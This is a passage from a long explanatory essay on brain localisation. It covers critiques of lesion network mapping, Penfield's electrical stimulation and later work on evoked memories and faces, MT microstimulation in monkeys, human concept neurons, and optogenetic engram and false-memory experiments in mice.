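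Martijn van den Heuvel of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam began to doubt the method in December 2024, when he noticed that a published network for psychosis resembled those for addiction and depression. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that he then found much the same network in studies of migraine, insomnia and vertigo. He and his colleagues published their criticism in *Nature Neuroscience* in January 2026. They argued that the method repeatedly samples the same healthy connections, so adding more lesions makes the result reflect the general properties of those connections more and the specific disorder less. Randomly placed, imaginary lesions gave essentially the same map. They based their conclusion on an analysis of more than 200 studies, according to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders*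 (2026).

Suppose a hypothetical brain has a hub and four other regions, numbered 1 to 4. The hub has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other regions, which have correlations of only 0.1 with one another. The researcher counts anything above 0.3 as a connection. Three patients with migraine have one lesion each, in regions 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and three patients with vertigo have one each, in regions 2, 3 and 4. For every patient, the hub is the only region connected to the lesion, so it appears in every map for both disorders. The same would happen with any other set of lesions outside the hub.

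### Whether the maps are specific to a disorder

Shan Siddiqi and Fox replied in February 2026 with a preprint, *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that they mainly objected to van den Heuvel's team leaving out specificity testing. Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their own data with such tests and concluded that the maps differed between conditions. Van den Heuvel answered that further testing can't overcome the basic problem of drawing every network from one set of healthy connections.

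Siddiqi and Fox are right that a comparison can remove what all the maps have in common. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, for example, compared lesions that had made people aggressive with 716 lesions that had caused 22 other syndromes. A hub connected to nearly every lesion will be about equally prominent in both groups, so the comparison should remove it. But van den Heuvel's criticism still applies to maps published without such a comparison. Fox admitted to Askham that his group had never published clear instructions for the analysis and that readers could easily miss the importance of these comparisons.

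Comparing the maps of two disorders can also show less than it seems to. All the maps use the same connections from healthy brains, so any difference between them has to come from where the patients' lesions were. If most of the lesions for one symptom lie in or near the visual cortex, the map will pick out the visual system. This is real information about the symptom, but older methods that look only at lesion locations could have shown much of it. Mapping the connections adds information when the lesions are scattered but connected to one place more often than chance would predict.

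Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and made a new map each time. A brain region passed the test only if it was connected to more of the real lesions than of the randomly moved ones. This makes it harder for hubs to pass, because they are connected to many lesions wherever the lesions fall. In 40 patients with visual problems, the test identified the visual cortex and a structure that relays signals from the eyes. In 43 amnesic patients it identified the hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex, and in 20 people who stuttered, the putamen, which helps to control movement. No region passed for migraine, for imaginary lesions or for a mixture of lesions from different disorders.

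These results partly support both sides. The migraine, imaginary and mixed lesions all overlapped strongly before the test, which fits van den Heuvel's argument that the usual procedure can produce an impressive network where none exists. The results also suggest that some networks are real. The migraine result is weak evidence either way, because it rested on only eleven places where earlier studies had found reduced grey matter, and a small sample can miss a real effect. Cui and colleagues also criticise the usual specificity test, which compares a symptom's lesions with a large collection of unrelated ones. Such a collection is close to a random scattering, so the comparison can't separate the symptom from closely related ones.

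Other researchers take positions in between. František Váša of King's College London told Askham that van den Heuvel's team had raised important concerns but had not shown that the maps contain no information about particular conditions. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critical paper for the journal, thinks the similarity may be interesting in itself, because she and her colleagues also found similar maps for unrelated conditions. Some newer studies use stricter tests. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* accepts that similar maps are not evidence of a circuit for depression, and compares its maps with ones from randomly placed starting points. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compares 21 cases with both random locations and 97 lesions that had not caused somatic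 symptoms.

### Predicting what a patient will lose

If a map shows which network a lesion disturbs, it should help predict what a new patient can't do. Alessandro Salvalaggio, Maurizio Corbetta and colleagues tested this in 2020 with stroke patients. According to the summary in *Mapping lesion, structural disconnection, and functional disconnection to symptoms in semantic aphasia*, estimates of which fibre tracts a stroke had cut predicted the patients' problems about as well as the location of the damage did. Estimates of lost functional connections, which lesion network mapping uses, predicted those problems poorly.

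Supporters of the method objected that Salvalaggio and colleagues had not used it in the standard way, and reported better predictions when they did. In *A novel stroke lesion network mapping approach*, the critics (Pini, Salvalaggio and colleagues, 2021) then tried to improve the method by changing how it summarises the signal inside a lesion. This gave more precise networks, but the predictions remained poor.

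It is unclear whether information about brain connections adds much to predictions based on the lesion itself. *Post-stroke outcome prediction based on lesion-derived features* reports that a lesion's location and size explain 10 to 35 per cent of the variation in patients' movement and thinking, while estimates of cut fibres explain 16 to 58 per cent. These ranges come from different studies, so they don't show that estimates of cut fibres predict better. In *Using in vivo functional and structural connectivity to predict chronic stroke aphasia*, researchers measured connections in the patients' own brains instead of using data from healthy people. These measurements predicted problems with language and thinking no better than the lesions did.

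The networks could be right even if they predict symptoms poorly, because patients differ in how their brains were organised before the stroke and in how well they recover, and a map of average connections includes neither. Even a network that predicted symptoms well would still be a set of correlated signals. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, points out that the method cannot show which part of a network causes a symptom, or whether a doctor should stimulate or suppress that part. He proposes using the maps to choose candidate circuits, then switching particular cells and connections in them on or off in animals.

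## Electrical stimulation and single-neuron recording

Unlike lesions, which remove tissue, electrical stimulation adds activity to existing tissue. It can therefore provide what Mace calls positive alteration, such as bringing back a memory.

Most of the human evidence comes from people with epilepsy, because surgeons already have a medical reason to put electrodes in their brains. As *Penfield, Wilder Graves* explains, many seizures begin with abnormal activity in a small region and then spread. The patient may notice an odd experience, called an aura, before the full seizure. If drugs don't work, a surgeon can remove the region where the seizures start, but has to find it and spare tissue that the patient needs for speech or movement.

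Wilder Penfield, an American neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated under local anaesthetic. The brain has no pain receptors, so his patients could stay awake and talk while he touched its surface with an electrode. If the current produced the patient's usual aura, he was probably close to the source of the seizures. If it stopped the patient speaking, he knew to spare that tissue.

### What Penfield's patients reported

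In 1934 Penfield operated on a 14-year-old girl, J.V., whose seizures began with a fright connected to a childhood memory. According to *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022), Penfield reproduced this aura by stimulating her parietal cortex. When he stimulated the upper part of her right temporal lobe, she cried out that many people were shouting at her for doing something wrong. He asked who they were, and she said she could hear her mother and brothers.

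Penfield called such reports experiential responses. *The Brain's Record of Auditory and Visual Experience* (Penfield and Perot, 1963) collected all of them from his career. He had operated on 1,132 patients and stimulated the temporal lobe in 520, of whom 40 (7.7 per cent) had an experiential response. Stimulating other parts of the brain never produced one. Critics often quote 40 out of 1,132, or 3.5 per cent, but that includes more than 600 people whose temporal lobes he never stimulated.

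Some patients said they were back in an earlier scene, seeing and hearing it, while still knowing they were in the operating theatre. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, reports that these experiences ended as soon as Penfield switched off the current and returned when he switched it on again. He thought that the electrode had started something like a film with a soundtrack, and that the brain keeps a permanent record of everything a person has been conscious of.

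If the electrode had been touching the record of one event, stimulating the same spot again should have brought back that event, and sometimes it did. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), Penfield described a woman who heard an orchestra play a tune when he stimulated one spot. He stimulated it thirty times, sometimes trying to mislead her about whether the current was on, and each time she heard the tune from the same point in the music.

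Other patients were less consistent. *The Myth About Wilder Penfield's Brain Zapping* (2025), a blog post by a writer who denies that brains store memories, reviews the cases in Penfield's book *The Excitable Cortex in Conscious Man*. One man, T.S., felt that he was in the bathroom at school. When Penfield stimulated a point nearby, T.S. mentioned a street corner, and when Penfield stimulated that point again, T.S. heard a song from a musical. A woman, M.M., heard a mother calling her little boy, apparently years earlier in her own neighbourhood. When Penfield later stimulated what seemed to be the same spot, she heard the same woman calling, this time at a lumber yard. M.M. added that she had never spent much time around lumber yards.

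The blog's author is right that remembering something during stimulation does not show that the memory was under the electrode, since people remember things all the time. But the orchestra is hard to explain as a coincidence. The current plainly affected these patients' experience, though it is hard to say what it was acting on.

### Whether the reports were memories

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) that Penfield had made three unjustified inferences. Penfield took the scenes for memories because they felt familiar, but things can feel familiar when they are not. He took them to be accurate because they were vivid, but the images people see as they fall asleep are vivid too. He also thought the brain's record of the past was complete because the scenes were often trivial, but remembering some trivial events doesn't show that a person has forgotten nothing.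 Neisser thought the scenes resembled dreams, which draw on the past without replaying it.

Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus developed this criticism in *On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain* (1980). They set aside patients who had heard only voices or music and those whose reports were too vague to classify. Few lifelike scenes remained, and even those seemed to them like reconstructions. M.M.'s lumber yard is a good example, because it is odd to relive an event in a place one hardly knows. They also cited a 1964 finding by George Mahl and colleagues that a patient's reports during stimulation depended on what she had been thinking about just before. That would make sense if the current disturbed her train of thought and she built a scene from whatever was already in mind.

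Penfield could not check a patient's report against a recording of the original event, and Sjöberg notes that no such recording exists for any published case. Without one, nobody can reliably tell from the description whether a memory is true or invented.

Curot, Busigny and colleagues (2017) reviewed eighty years of cases and added their own in *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation*. According to Sjöberg, they found about 112 such patients in the published literature. The blog post quotes the review's estimate that 0.3 to 0.59 per cent of stimulations produce a reminiscence, or roughly one in 170 to 330. Penfield's 7.7 per cent is higher because it is a percentage of patients, each of whom he stimulated many times.

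Curot and colleagues found that most of the reminiscences were vague and few described a particular event in any detail. They concluded that the evidence did not support Penfield's idea of a permanent record. The temporal lobe accounted for 94.1 per cent of the stimulations that produced a reminiscence, although surgeons had also stimulated frontal and parietal areas that take part in memory. Stimulating the rhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, mostly evoked facts about the patient's own life, while only stimulation of the hippocampus evoked events. The site therefore gave some indication of the kind of memory a stimulation would evoke, but not of the particular memory.

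Sjöberg explains the reports as errors about the source of an experience. On this theory, people judge whether a mental image is a memory from its characteristics, usually without noticing, and can judge wrongly. Reports of remembered voices and music all came from stimulation near the primary auditory cortex. The current might have made the patient hear a meaningless sound, which she then interpreted as people talking and finally as her family.

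The surgeon's questions may encourage such errors. Surgeons still stimulate awake patients' brains when removing tumours, but Sjöberg reports that nobody has published an experiential response from these operations in the past half century. One explanation is that these surgeons don't ask about memories. The highest rate of experiential responses comes from a trial in which 20 of 42 people with Alzheimer's disease had them when doctors stimulated the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with other structures. Those patients knew that the treatment was supposed to affect their memory. But one of them recalled helping a man find something on his property, and at a higher voltage added that it had happened at night around Halloween. Expectation alone would not obviously explain the added detail, unless the patient could feel the change in voltage.

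Controlled tests give the theory more support. In 1982, Itzhak Fried and colleagues showed patients faces and tilted lines, then asked them to pick out what they had seen. Stimulating the upper temporal lobe while the patients were choosing made them more likely to pick faces or lines they had not seen. Sjöberg infers from this that experiential responses are errors of the same kind. This goes too far, because if a region helps people retrieve memories, a current there might usually disrupt retrieval but occasionally trigger it. Even an invented scene has to be made from stored knowledge, such as what the patient's mother sounds like, so stimulation can evidently draw on that knowledge whether or not it replays an event.

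A later case comes closer to what Penfield was looking for. Neuroskeptic (2011), in *The Brain's High School Spot*, describes a man in his thirties whom Joshua Jacobs and colleagues studied in Philadelphia. Stimulating one spot in his left temporal lobe made him remember his time at high school. When Jacobs's group recorded from that spot without stimulating it, its activity was different when he remembered things about high school than when he remembered other things. Both methods therefore linked the spot to the same topic. But this was one spot in one patient, and it seemed to be linked to a whole period of his life, which is much broader than a single memory.

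### Changing how a face looks

Perception is easier to study than memory because researchers know what the patient is looking at. Part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds more strongly to faces than to other things. *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception* (Josef Parvizi and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient with epilepsy in whom the researchers found two such sites, using fMRI and recordings from the brain's surface. When they stimulated these sites while he looked at Parvizi, he said that Parvizi had turned into somebody else, with a sagging nose. Other objects in the room changed much less than the face did. When the researchers only pretended to switch on the current, he saw no change.

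In *Facephenes and Rainbows* (2017), Gerwin Schalk and colleagues electrically stimulated sites in a patient's brain that responded to faces. He saw parts of a face appear on things that had none, including a plain box. When they stimulated nearby sites that responded to colour, he saw rainbow colours. These results fit the idea that the face sites do something specific to faces, since merely disrupting vision would be unlikely to add eyes and a mouth to a box.

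Both of these were single patients. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a larger set of tests, in which researchers stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only when the current was real, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because they lacked the time and equipment for a properly controlled experiment at the bedside.

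Stimulating a site that responds to faces also doesn't always change how faces look. Vinitha Rangarajan, Parvizi and colleagues found in 2014 that the left and right fusiform gyri both contained face-selective sites. In ten patients, five with electrodes on each side, only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. Stimulation on the left produced flashes of light and other changes unrelated to faces. A researcher with only the recordings would have had no reason to treat the two sides differently. The left side may contribute to face recognition in ways these tests did not measure, such as helping to recall a person's name.

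### Shifting a monkey's judgement

The strongest stimulation experiments targeted the motion area MT in monkeys. Each neuron there has a preferred direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons mostly share it. A current small enough to affect only one cluster should therefore add a signal for that cluster's preferred direction.

C. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested this in *Cortical Microstimulation Influences Perceptual Judgements of Motion Direction* (1990). A monkey watched a patch of flickering dots for one second. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, and the rest moved at random. The monkey then looked towards one of two lights to show which of two opposite directions it had seen. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters passed a 10-microampere current through a fine electrode among neurons that preferred one of the two directions.

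The current made the monkeys choose that direction more often. The experimenters measured the effect as the amount of real motion that would have changed the choices equally. If a monkey normally divides its choices evenly between up and down when no dots move together, but with the current on does so only when 10 per cent of the dots are moving down, then the current has the same effect as 10 per cent of the dots moving up. Salzman and colleagues often found shifts of around this size, and sometimes shifts about twice as large. These shifts are large, because trained monkeys can often judge the direction correctly when fewer than a fifth of the dots move together.

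A larger series of experiments gave the same result. In 1992 Salzman, Newsome and colleagues reported that stimulation had a significant effect in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of those 89 the monkeys' choices shifted towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction.

These experiments avoid most of the problems with Penfield's. The experimenters recorded the neurons first and predicted what the current would do, whereas Penfield found out what a site did by stimulating it. They also knew exactly what was on the screen. The monkey had no theory about what the current was for, and since it got juice for reporting the real motion, it had nothing to gain from following the current. Newsome and Edmond Paré had reported in 1988 that damaging MT with a toxin made monkeys much worse at judging motion but no worse at detecting contrast. Activity in MT carries information about motion, and adding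 or removing activity there changes the monkey's judgement in the expected way. This is good evidence that the monkey's brain uses the information.

It is less clear how the current affected the monkey's experience. The monkey may have seen the dots drift upwards, or it may have seen the same flicker as before and felt inclined to look at the upper light. Either way, the experiment shows that MT activity contributes to the judgement. It doesn't show that the judgement takes place in MT, since other areas have to compare the signals for the two directions and move the eyes.

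### From a stimulated site to a location

Anyone who argues that a memory or perception is located where an electrode produces it has to rule out the possibility that the stimulation produces it by activating another part of the brain.

When surgeons stimulate the brain, they commonly use a few milliamperes, hundreds of times the current in the MT experiments, through contacts a few millimetres wide, and so affect a great many neurons at once. In MT, Chieko Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome found in 1993 that raising the current to 80 microamperes often weakened the shift towards the preferred direction and made the monkeys less accurate, presumably because the current had spread to neurons that preferred other directions. In 2009 Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and R. Clay Reid watched individual neurons and found that even weak stimulation activated a sparse scattering of them, some far from the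 electrode. The current was exciting fibres that ran past the electrode's tip, and the cells these fibres belonged to could be some distance away.

Activity evoked by stimulation also travels along the brain's normal connections. Pierre Gloor and colleagues compared recordings from deep and surface electrodes in 1982 and found that experiential responses occurred only when the amygdala, hippocampus or nearby structures became active. Penfield may therefore have activated these structures by stimulating the surface. Surgeons sometimes later removed the tissue they had stimulated, and the patients could still remember the experiences they had reported. Penfield came to believe that the electrode activated a record stored elsewhere.

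The face experiments have the same weakness. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient with electrodes in several face-selective regions in both hemispheres. Stimulating any one of four of these regions reduced face-selective activity in others, including some in the opposite hemisphere. When a patient sees a face change during stimulation of one site, the change could therefore come from that site, from any of the regions the stimulation disturbs, or from the network as a whole. The stimulated site is still part of whatever produces the percept, but the percept need not depend on it more than on the other regions.

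A patient's expectations can also produce a report that the current did not cause. Sham stimulation controls for this if the patient can't tell when the current is on. It does not control for spread or distant activation, which are real effects of the current. Controlling for those requires recording from other areas during stimulation or activating only chosen cells, for example with optogenetics.

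### Neurons that respond to one person

Some patients spend a week or two in hospital with electrodes deep in the brain while doctors wait for a seizure and trace where it begins. Fried, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, Los Angeles, added fine wires to the electrode tips to pick up the spikes of individual neurons. The patients can look at pictures on a laptop while they wait.

For *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Fried and colleagues recorded 993 units in the hippocampus and neighbouring areas of eight patients. A unit is a single neuron or a few neurons whose spikes can't be told apart in the recording. In a first session, patients saw about 94 pictures on average of people, animals, objects and places, six times each. The researchers picked out the pictures that had made at least one unit fire strongly.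 In a second session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in those pictures.

Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. One unit in a patient's hippocampus fired at all the pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and barely responded to the others. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some in which a mask hid much of her face, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. The name looks nothing like the face, so the unit cannot have been responding to a shared visual feature. A third unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and to its name, but also to a picture of the Baha'i temple in Delhi, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The unit's activity therefore matched what he thought he was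 seeing, which is some evidence of the capacity for error that philosophers look for in a representation.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that the patient had more than one cell for Jennifer Aniston, although newspapers wrote about the "Jennifer Aniston neuron". They recorded about 47 units per session from the medial temporal lobes, which contain around a billion neurons. If only one cell responded to each person, a session with 94 pictures would have a chance of about 94 × 47 in a billion of finding a match, or less than one in 200,000. Yet they found responsive units in session after session.

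From results like these, they estimated that fewer than two million of the billion neurons respond to any one thing. With two million, the expected number of matches per session is 94 × 47 × 0.002, or about nine. This is the right order of magnitude, since the study found 132 responsive units in 21 sessions, or about six per session. They also estimated that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 things, assuming that an adult can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000. A cell that responds to 100 things out of 20,000 would respond to an average of about 0.5 things in a set of 94. It would usually seem to respond to nothing, and when it did respond, it would often seem to respond to only one person. When the researchers tested the Aniston unit again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted in the same television series.

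This evidence suggests that the memory of a person involves many cells, each of which takes part in many memories. The trace is therefore distributed, though much more sparsely than Lashley imagined. This also helps explain why stimulation works better for motion perception than for memory. Neurons in MT that respond most to the same direction of motion are close together, so a current can activate them as a group. In the hippocampus, neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated people and things, so a current would activate parts of many memories at once, perhaps none of them strongly enough for the person to recall it.

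In 2008, Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv, Fried and colleagues tested whether neurons that respond to what a patient sees also fire when the patient remembers it. They showed patients short film clips and later asked them to recall the clips aloud, with nothing on the screen. Neurons that had fired during a particular clip fired again just before the patient mentioned it. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (2015), Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried reported recordings of neurons made while patients learned new associations. One neuron responded to a member of the patient's family but not to the Eiffel Tower. After the patient learned to associate the two by seeing them in one picture, the neuron responded to the tower as well. The change took only a few trials.

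These neurons come close to meeting the definition of engram cells, since they were active during learning, changed with it and, in the film experiment, were active again at recall. But the researchers only recorded the neurons' activity. Nobody has shown that silencing the neurons that respond to a person makes the patient forget that person, and the firing before recall could result from remembering that begins elsewhere.

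More recent studies reach different conclusions about what such a neuron represents when it fires again. In *Hippocampal Neurons Code Individual Episodic Memories in Humans* (2023), Luca Kolibius and colleagues recorded neurons in 30 people who learned to associate pictures. Some neurons in the hippocampus fired when a person learned one particular combination and again when they remembered it, and the researchers could not explain this as a response to any single picture. In *Lack of Context Modulation in Human Single Neuron Responses in the Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025), Hernan Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues put the same person or place into two different stories. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97 per cent responded alike in both stories while the patients were learning them, and all did so during recall. The researchers could identify the person or place from the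 firing, but not which of the two stories it was.

Rey and colleagues mostly followed neurons they already knew responded to a person or place, while Kolibius and colleagues searched for any neuron that fired for one combination. Both kinds of neuron may exist. If so, the neurons Rey and colleagues recorded would help supply the people and places in a memory, and something else would have to record what happened to them.

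## Tagging, silencing and reactivating memory cells in mice

Researchers could not switch off the neurons that fired again just before some patients described a film clip, so they could not test whether the memory depended on those neurons. In mice, researchers can label the neurons that are active during learning and, days later, examine, kill, silence or activate those same neurons. Unlike Lashley's lesions, labelling lets experimenters choose cells by their activity during learning.

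### Labelling the active cells

A neuron that has just been very active switches on certain genes, including one called *c-fos*. The products of these genes disappear within hours, so researchers need a way to turn this brief signal into a lasting label. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, did so as follows:

1. They used mice with an added gene that switches on whenever *c-fos* does and makes a protein called tTA.
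2. They injected a virus into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus in which only 2 to 4 per cent of the main cells are active in any one place. The virus carried a gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it. The gene works only if tTA switches it on.
3. They fed the mice doxycycline, an antibiotic that blocks tTA. While the mice were eating it, no cells made channelrhodopsin.
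4. They stopped the doxycycline for two days and then trained the mice. Dentate cells that were active during this period made channelrhodopsin.
5. They started the doxycycline again, which ended the labelling. Light from an optical fibre would now directly activate only the labelled cells.

The channelrhodopsin lasted at least five days and was gone after thirty. Other laboratories use the same approach with a protein that silences neurons, or with an artificial receptor that lets a drug control the neurons.

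The method's main weakness is that it also labels cells that were active while the mouse was in its home cage, because training takes minutes but labelling continues for a day or more.

In 2015 Sheena Josselyn, Stefan Köhler and Paul Frankland used Semon's writings to set four criteria for deciding whether such cells belong to an engram. An engram must be a lasting change that a specific experience produces (persistence). Cues must be able to reactivate it so that it affects behaviour (ecphory). It must reflect what happened during the experience and predict what the animal can later recall (content). It must also be able to exist while the animal is neither learning nor recalling (dormancy).

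### Cells active at learning and again at recall

Reijmers, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *Localization of a Stable Neural Correlate of Associative Memory*, labelled neurons in the amygdala while mice learned to fear a tone. Three days later, according to *Memory engrams*, they put the mice back in the training box and stained the brain for another gene that activity switches on. More neurons carried both labels than expected by chance, and mice with more of these double-labelled neurons showed more fear.

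Some neurons will carry both labels by chance, even if learning and recall are unrelated. If researchers label 10 per cent of the cells during learning, and an independent 10 per cent fire at recall, about 1 per cent of all the cells (0.10 × 0.10) will belong to both groups. Only an overlap reliably larger than this suggests that recall uses the same cells as learning.

Josselyn, Köhler and Frankland reported that fewer than 10 per cent of the labelled cells fired again in the studies they reviewed. Whether that is more than chance predicts depends on how many cells fire at recall. In the example above, chance predicts that exactly 10 per cent of the labelled cells will fire again. In the dentate gyrus, where typically only 3 per cent of cells are active on each occasion, chance predicts 3 per cent, so 10 per cent would be more than three times as many.

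*Memory engrams* gives the overlap in the 2007 experiment as about 11 per cent of all cells. This figure is impossible if fewer than 10 per cent of the labelled cells fired again, so one review's percentage is probably based on a different total. The reviews agree that the overlap was greater than chance.

Most labelled cells stay silent at recall. The long labelling period probably explains much of this, since many of the labelled cells may have had nothing to do with the training. With a method that has a much shorter time window, up to about 40 per cent of labelled cells fired again in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The group of cells that supports a memory may also shrink after learning.

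Liu and colleagues labelled the dentate cells that were active in one box and then trained the mice in another. The cells active in the two boxes overlapped only as much as expected by chance. *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (Ramirez, Liu and colleagues, 2013) reports the same result for visits to two different boxes, but substantial overlap for two visits to the same box. Which dentate cells fire therefore depends on where the mouse is. This doesn't show that the cells store anything, because the same sights and smells could activate the same cells twice without any memory.

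### Killing or silencing the cells

In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Jin-Hee Han, Josselyn and colleagues made mice lose their fear of a tone by killing neurons in the amygdala that the researchers had helped to recruit into the memory. This is the example of negative alteration mentioned earlier. They used a virus to give some neurons extra CREB, a protein that makes neurons more excitable during training and therefore more likely to become part of the memory. The virus also made these neurons vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, which mouse cells normally resist. After the toxin had killed the neurons, the mice could still learn to fear the tone again, so they had not lost the ability to hear it, learn or freeze.

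Where the memory was stored in this experiment depended partly on which neurons received the virus. A different set of neurons could presumably have supported the same fear, so researchers have no reason to expect the memory to be stored in corresponding cells in two mice.

The word "erasure" in the title is stronger than the evidence. The dead neurons may have held the memory, or the mice may only have needed them to retrieve it. In the same year, Yu Zhou, Alcino Silva and colleagues used a drug to temporarily silence neurons with extra CREB. The mice showed less fear during the silencing and normal fear once it ended, so the memory had survived.

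Researchers have obtained similar results by silencing cells labelled during learning. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Christine Denny and colleagues used light to silence labelled dentate cells during recall, and the mice showed less fear. Kazumasa Tanaka, Brian Wiltgen and colleagues did the same in CA1 in 2014. They also tested whether silencing a group of hippocampal cells would disrupt any memory. They labelled cells while the mice were in one box, then silenced them while the mice learned to fear another, so that those cells could not take part in the new memory. Silencing the same cells later left the fear of the second box intact, so the effect depends on which cells are silenced.

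### Driving recall with light

Liu and colleagues tested whether activating the labelled cells was enough to produce recall. To measure how much the mice froze before training, they put them in box A for 12 minutes a day for five days, with the light on for two three-minute periods each day. They then trained the mice in box B, which had a different smell, floor and lighting. Over three sessions, the mice heard a tone twelve times, and each tone ended with a shock. The researchers then returned the mice to box A, where they had never been shocked, for another five days of tests with the light on and off.

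| Cells that would respond to the light | Mice | Share of time frozen in box A with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Active during two days that included training; light on one side of the brain | 12 | about 15% |
| Active during one day that included training; light on one side | 5 | about 25% |
| Active during two days that included training; light on both sides | 6 | about 35% |
| Active during the same procedure without shocks | 12 | no increase |
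| None, because the label was only fluorescent | 12 | no increase |
| Active in a third box; the mice received shocks elsewhere | 5 | no significant increase |

Mice typically freeze about 60 per cent of the time when they return to a box where they have received shocks. The light produced less freezing, but freezing increased when the researchers labelled fewer irrelevant cells or activated cells on both sides of the brain. The controls show that neither the light itself nor activity in an arbitrary group of dentate cells was enough to cause freezing. The mice trained without shocks are especially informative because they had about as many labelled cells as the mice that froze.

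*Memory engrams* reports evidence against the possibility that the light caused freezing through a built-in route from the dentate gyrus. When researchers silenced CA1 during training so that the mice could not learn, later activating the labelled dentate cells did not make the mice freeze.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the dentate cells represented the box, and that the fear came from their connection with cells in the amygdala that had responded to the shock. They did not claim that recall needs the dentate cells. The hippocampus has several parallel pathways, and mice could still learn and recall a fear of a box when one of the main outputs from the dentate gyrus was disabled. But Denny's silencing experiment suggests that the dentate cells normally contribute to recall.

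In 2014 Adelaide Yiu, Josselyn and colleagues used a drug to trigger recall. Just before training, they made a small random group of amygdala neurons more excitable so that these neurons would become part of the memory. Later activating these neurons made the mice freeze in a new box, while activating a similar number of other neurons did not.

### Making a false memory

If activating dentate cells reminds a mouse of a box, the mouse should learn something new about that box even while somewhere else. Ramirez and colleagues labelled the dentate cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box, A. The next day they gave the mice shocks in a different box, B, while using light to activate the cells from A. The mice later froze more than usual in box A, where they had never received a shock, but not in a new box, C. The experiment used eight mice with light-sensitive labelled cells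 and six whose labelled cells only fluoresced.

In a larger version of the experiment, the mice also visited box C before the shocks. Again, the eleven mice whose A cells were activated by light during the shocks learned to fear A. Twelve mice with fluorescent labels did not, nor did nine mice with light-sensitive cells that received no light during the shocks. When the researchers labelled cells in C instead, the mice froze in C but not in A, so the researchers could choose which of the two boxes the mice would fear.

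The false memory resembled an ordinary one in several ways. It activated parts of the amygdala that ordinary fear memories activate. Activating the labelled cells in yet another box made the mice freeze for about 25 per cent of the time. In a separate test with two connected chambers, mice avoided the one whose labelled cells the researchers had activated during the shocks.

The mice also learned less fear of box B, where they had really received the shocks. Animals often learn less about each of two signals when both come before the same event, such as a light and a tone before a shock. The activated cells seem to have competed with the sights and smells of box B as a sign of danger.

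Calling this a false memory is reasonable if the term means that the mouse fears a place because of something that did not happen there. But a person with a false memory may seem to recall an event in detail, and nobody knows whether the mouse has any such experience.

The experiment still relied on a real visit to A and real shocks. In 2015 Noriaki Ohkawa, Kaoru Inokuchi and colleagues labelled CA1 cells that were active in a harmless box and amygdala cells that were active during a shock elsewhere. When they later activated both groups together, without giving another shock, the mice began to fear the harmless box. In 2019 Gisella Vetere, Frankland and colleagues gave mice a memory of a smell without using either the smell or a shock. They activated nerve fibres that respond to a particular smell, together with a pathway that carries either an unpleasant or a rewarding signal. The mice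 later avoided or approached the real smell accordingly.

### One memory across many regions

Activating cells in one part of the brain can make a mouse freeze because those cells are connected to cells in other parts. In 2014 Kiriana Cowansage, Mark Mayford and colleagues labelled cells in the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, while mice learned to fear a box. Activating these cells made the mice freeze and also activated labelled cells in the amygdala. In Tanaka's experiment, silencing labelled cells in CA1 reduced the activity of labelled cells in the cortex.

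*Memory engrams* uses Semon's term "engram complex" for all the connected groups of cells that support one memory. Dheeraj Roy, Tonegawa and colleagues (2022) tried to map one in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*. They measured activity in 247 brain regions and used the responses to training and recall to identify 117 that were likely to hold part of a fear memory. They then tested some of these regions by activating labelled cells while the mice were in a harmless box. Using a drug to activate several regions at once produced stronger recall than activating one.

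This supports the idea of a distributed trace, but it doesn't prove that all 117 regions store the memory. A region may be active at both training and recall because the mouse is frightened both times. The stronger recall may also have come partly from activating more cells, since Liu's mice froze more when light activated cells on both sides of the same region. To test this, researchers would need to compare activating the same number of cells within one region and across several.

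### Cells from different moments of learning

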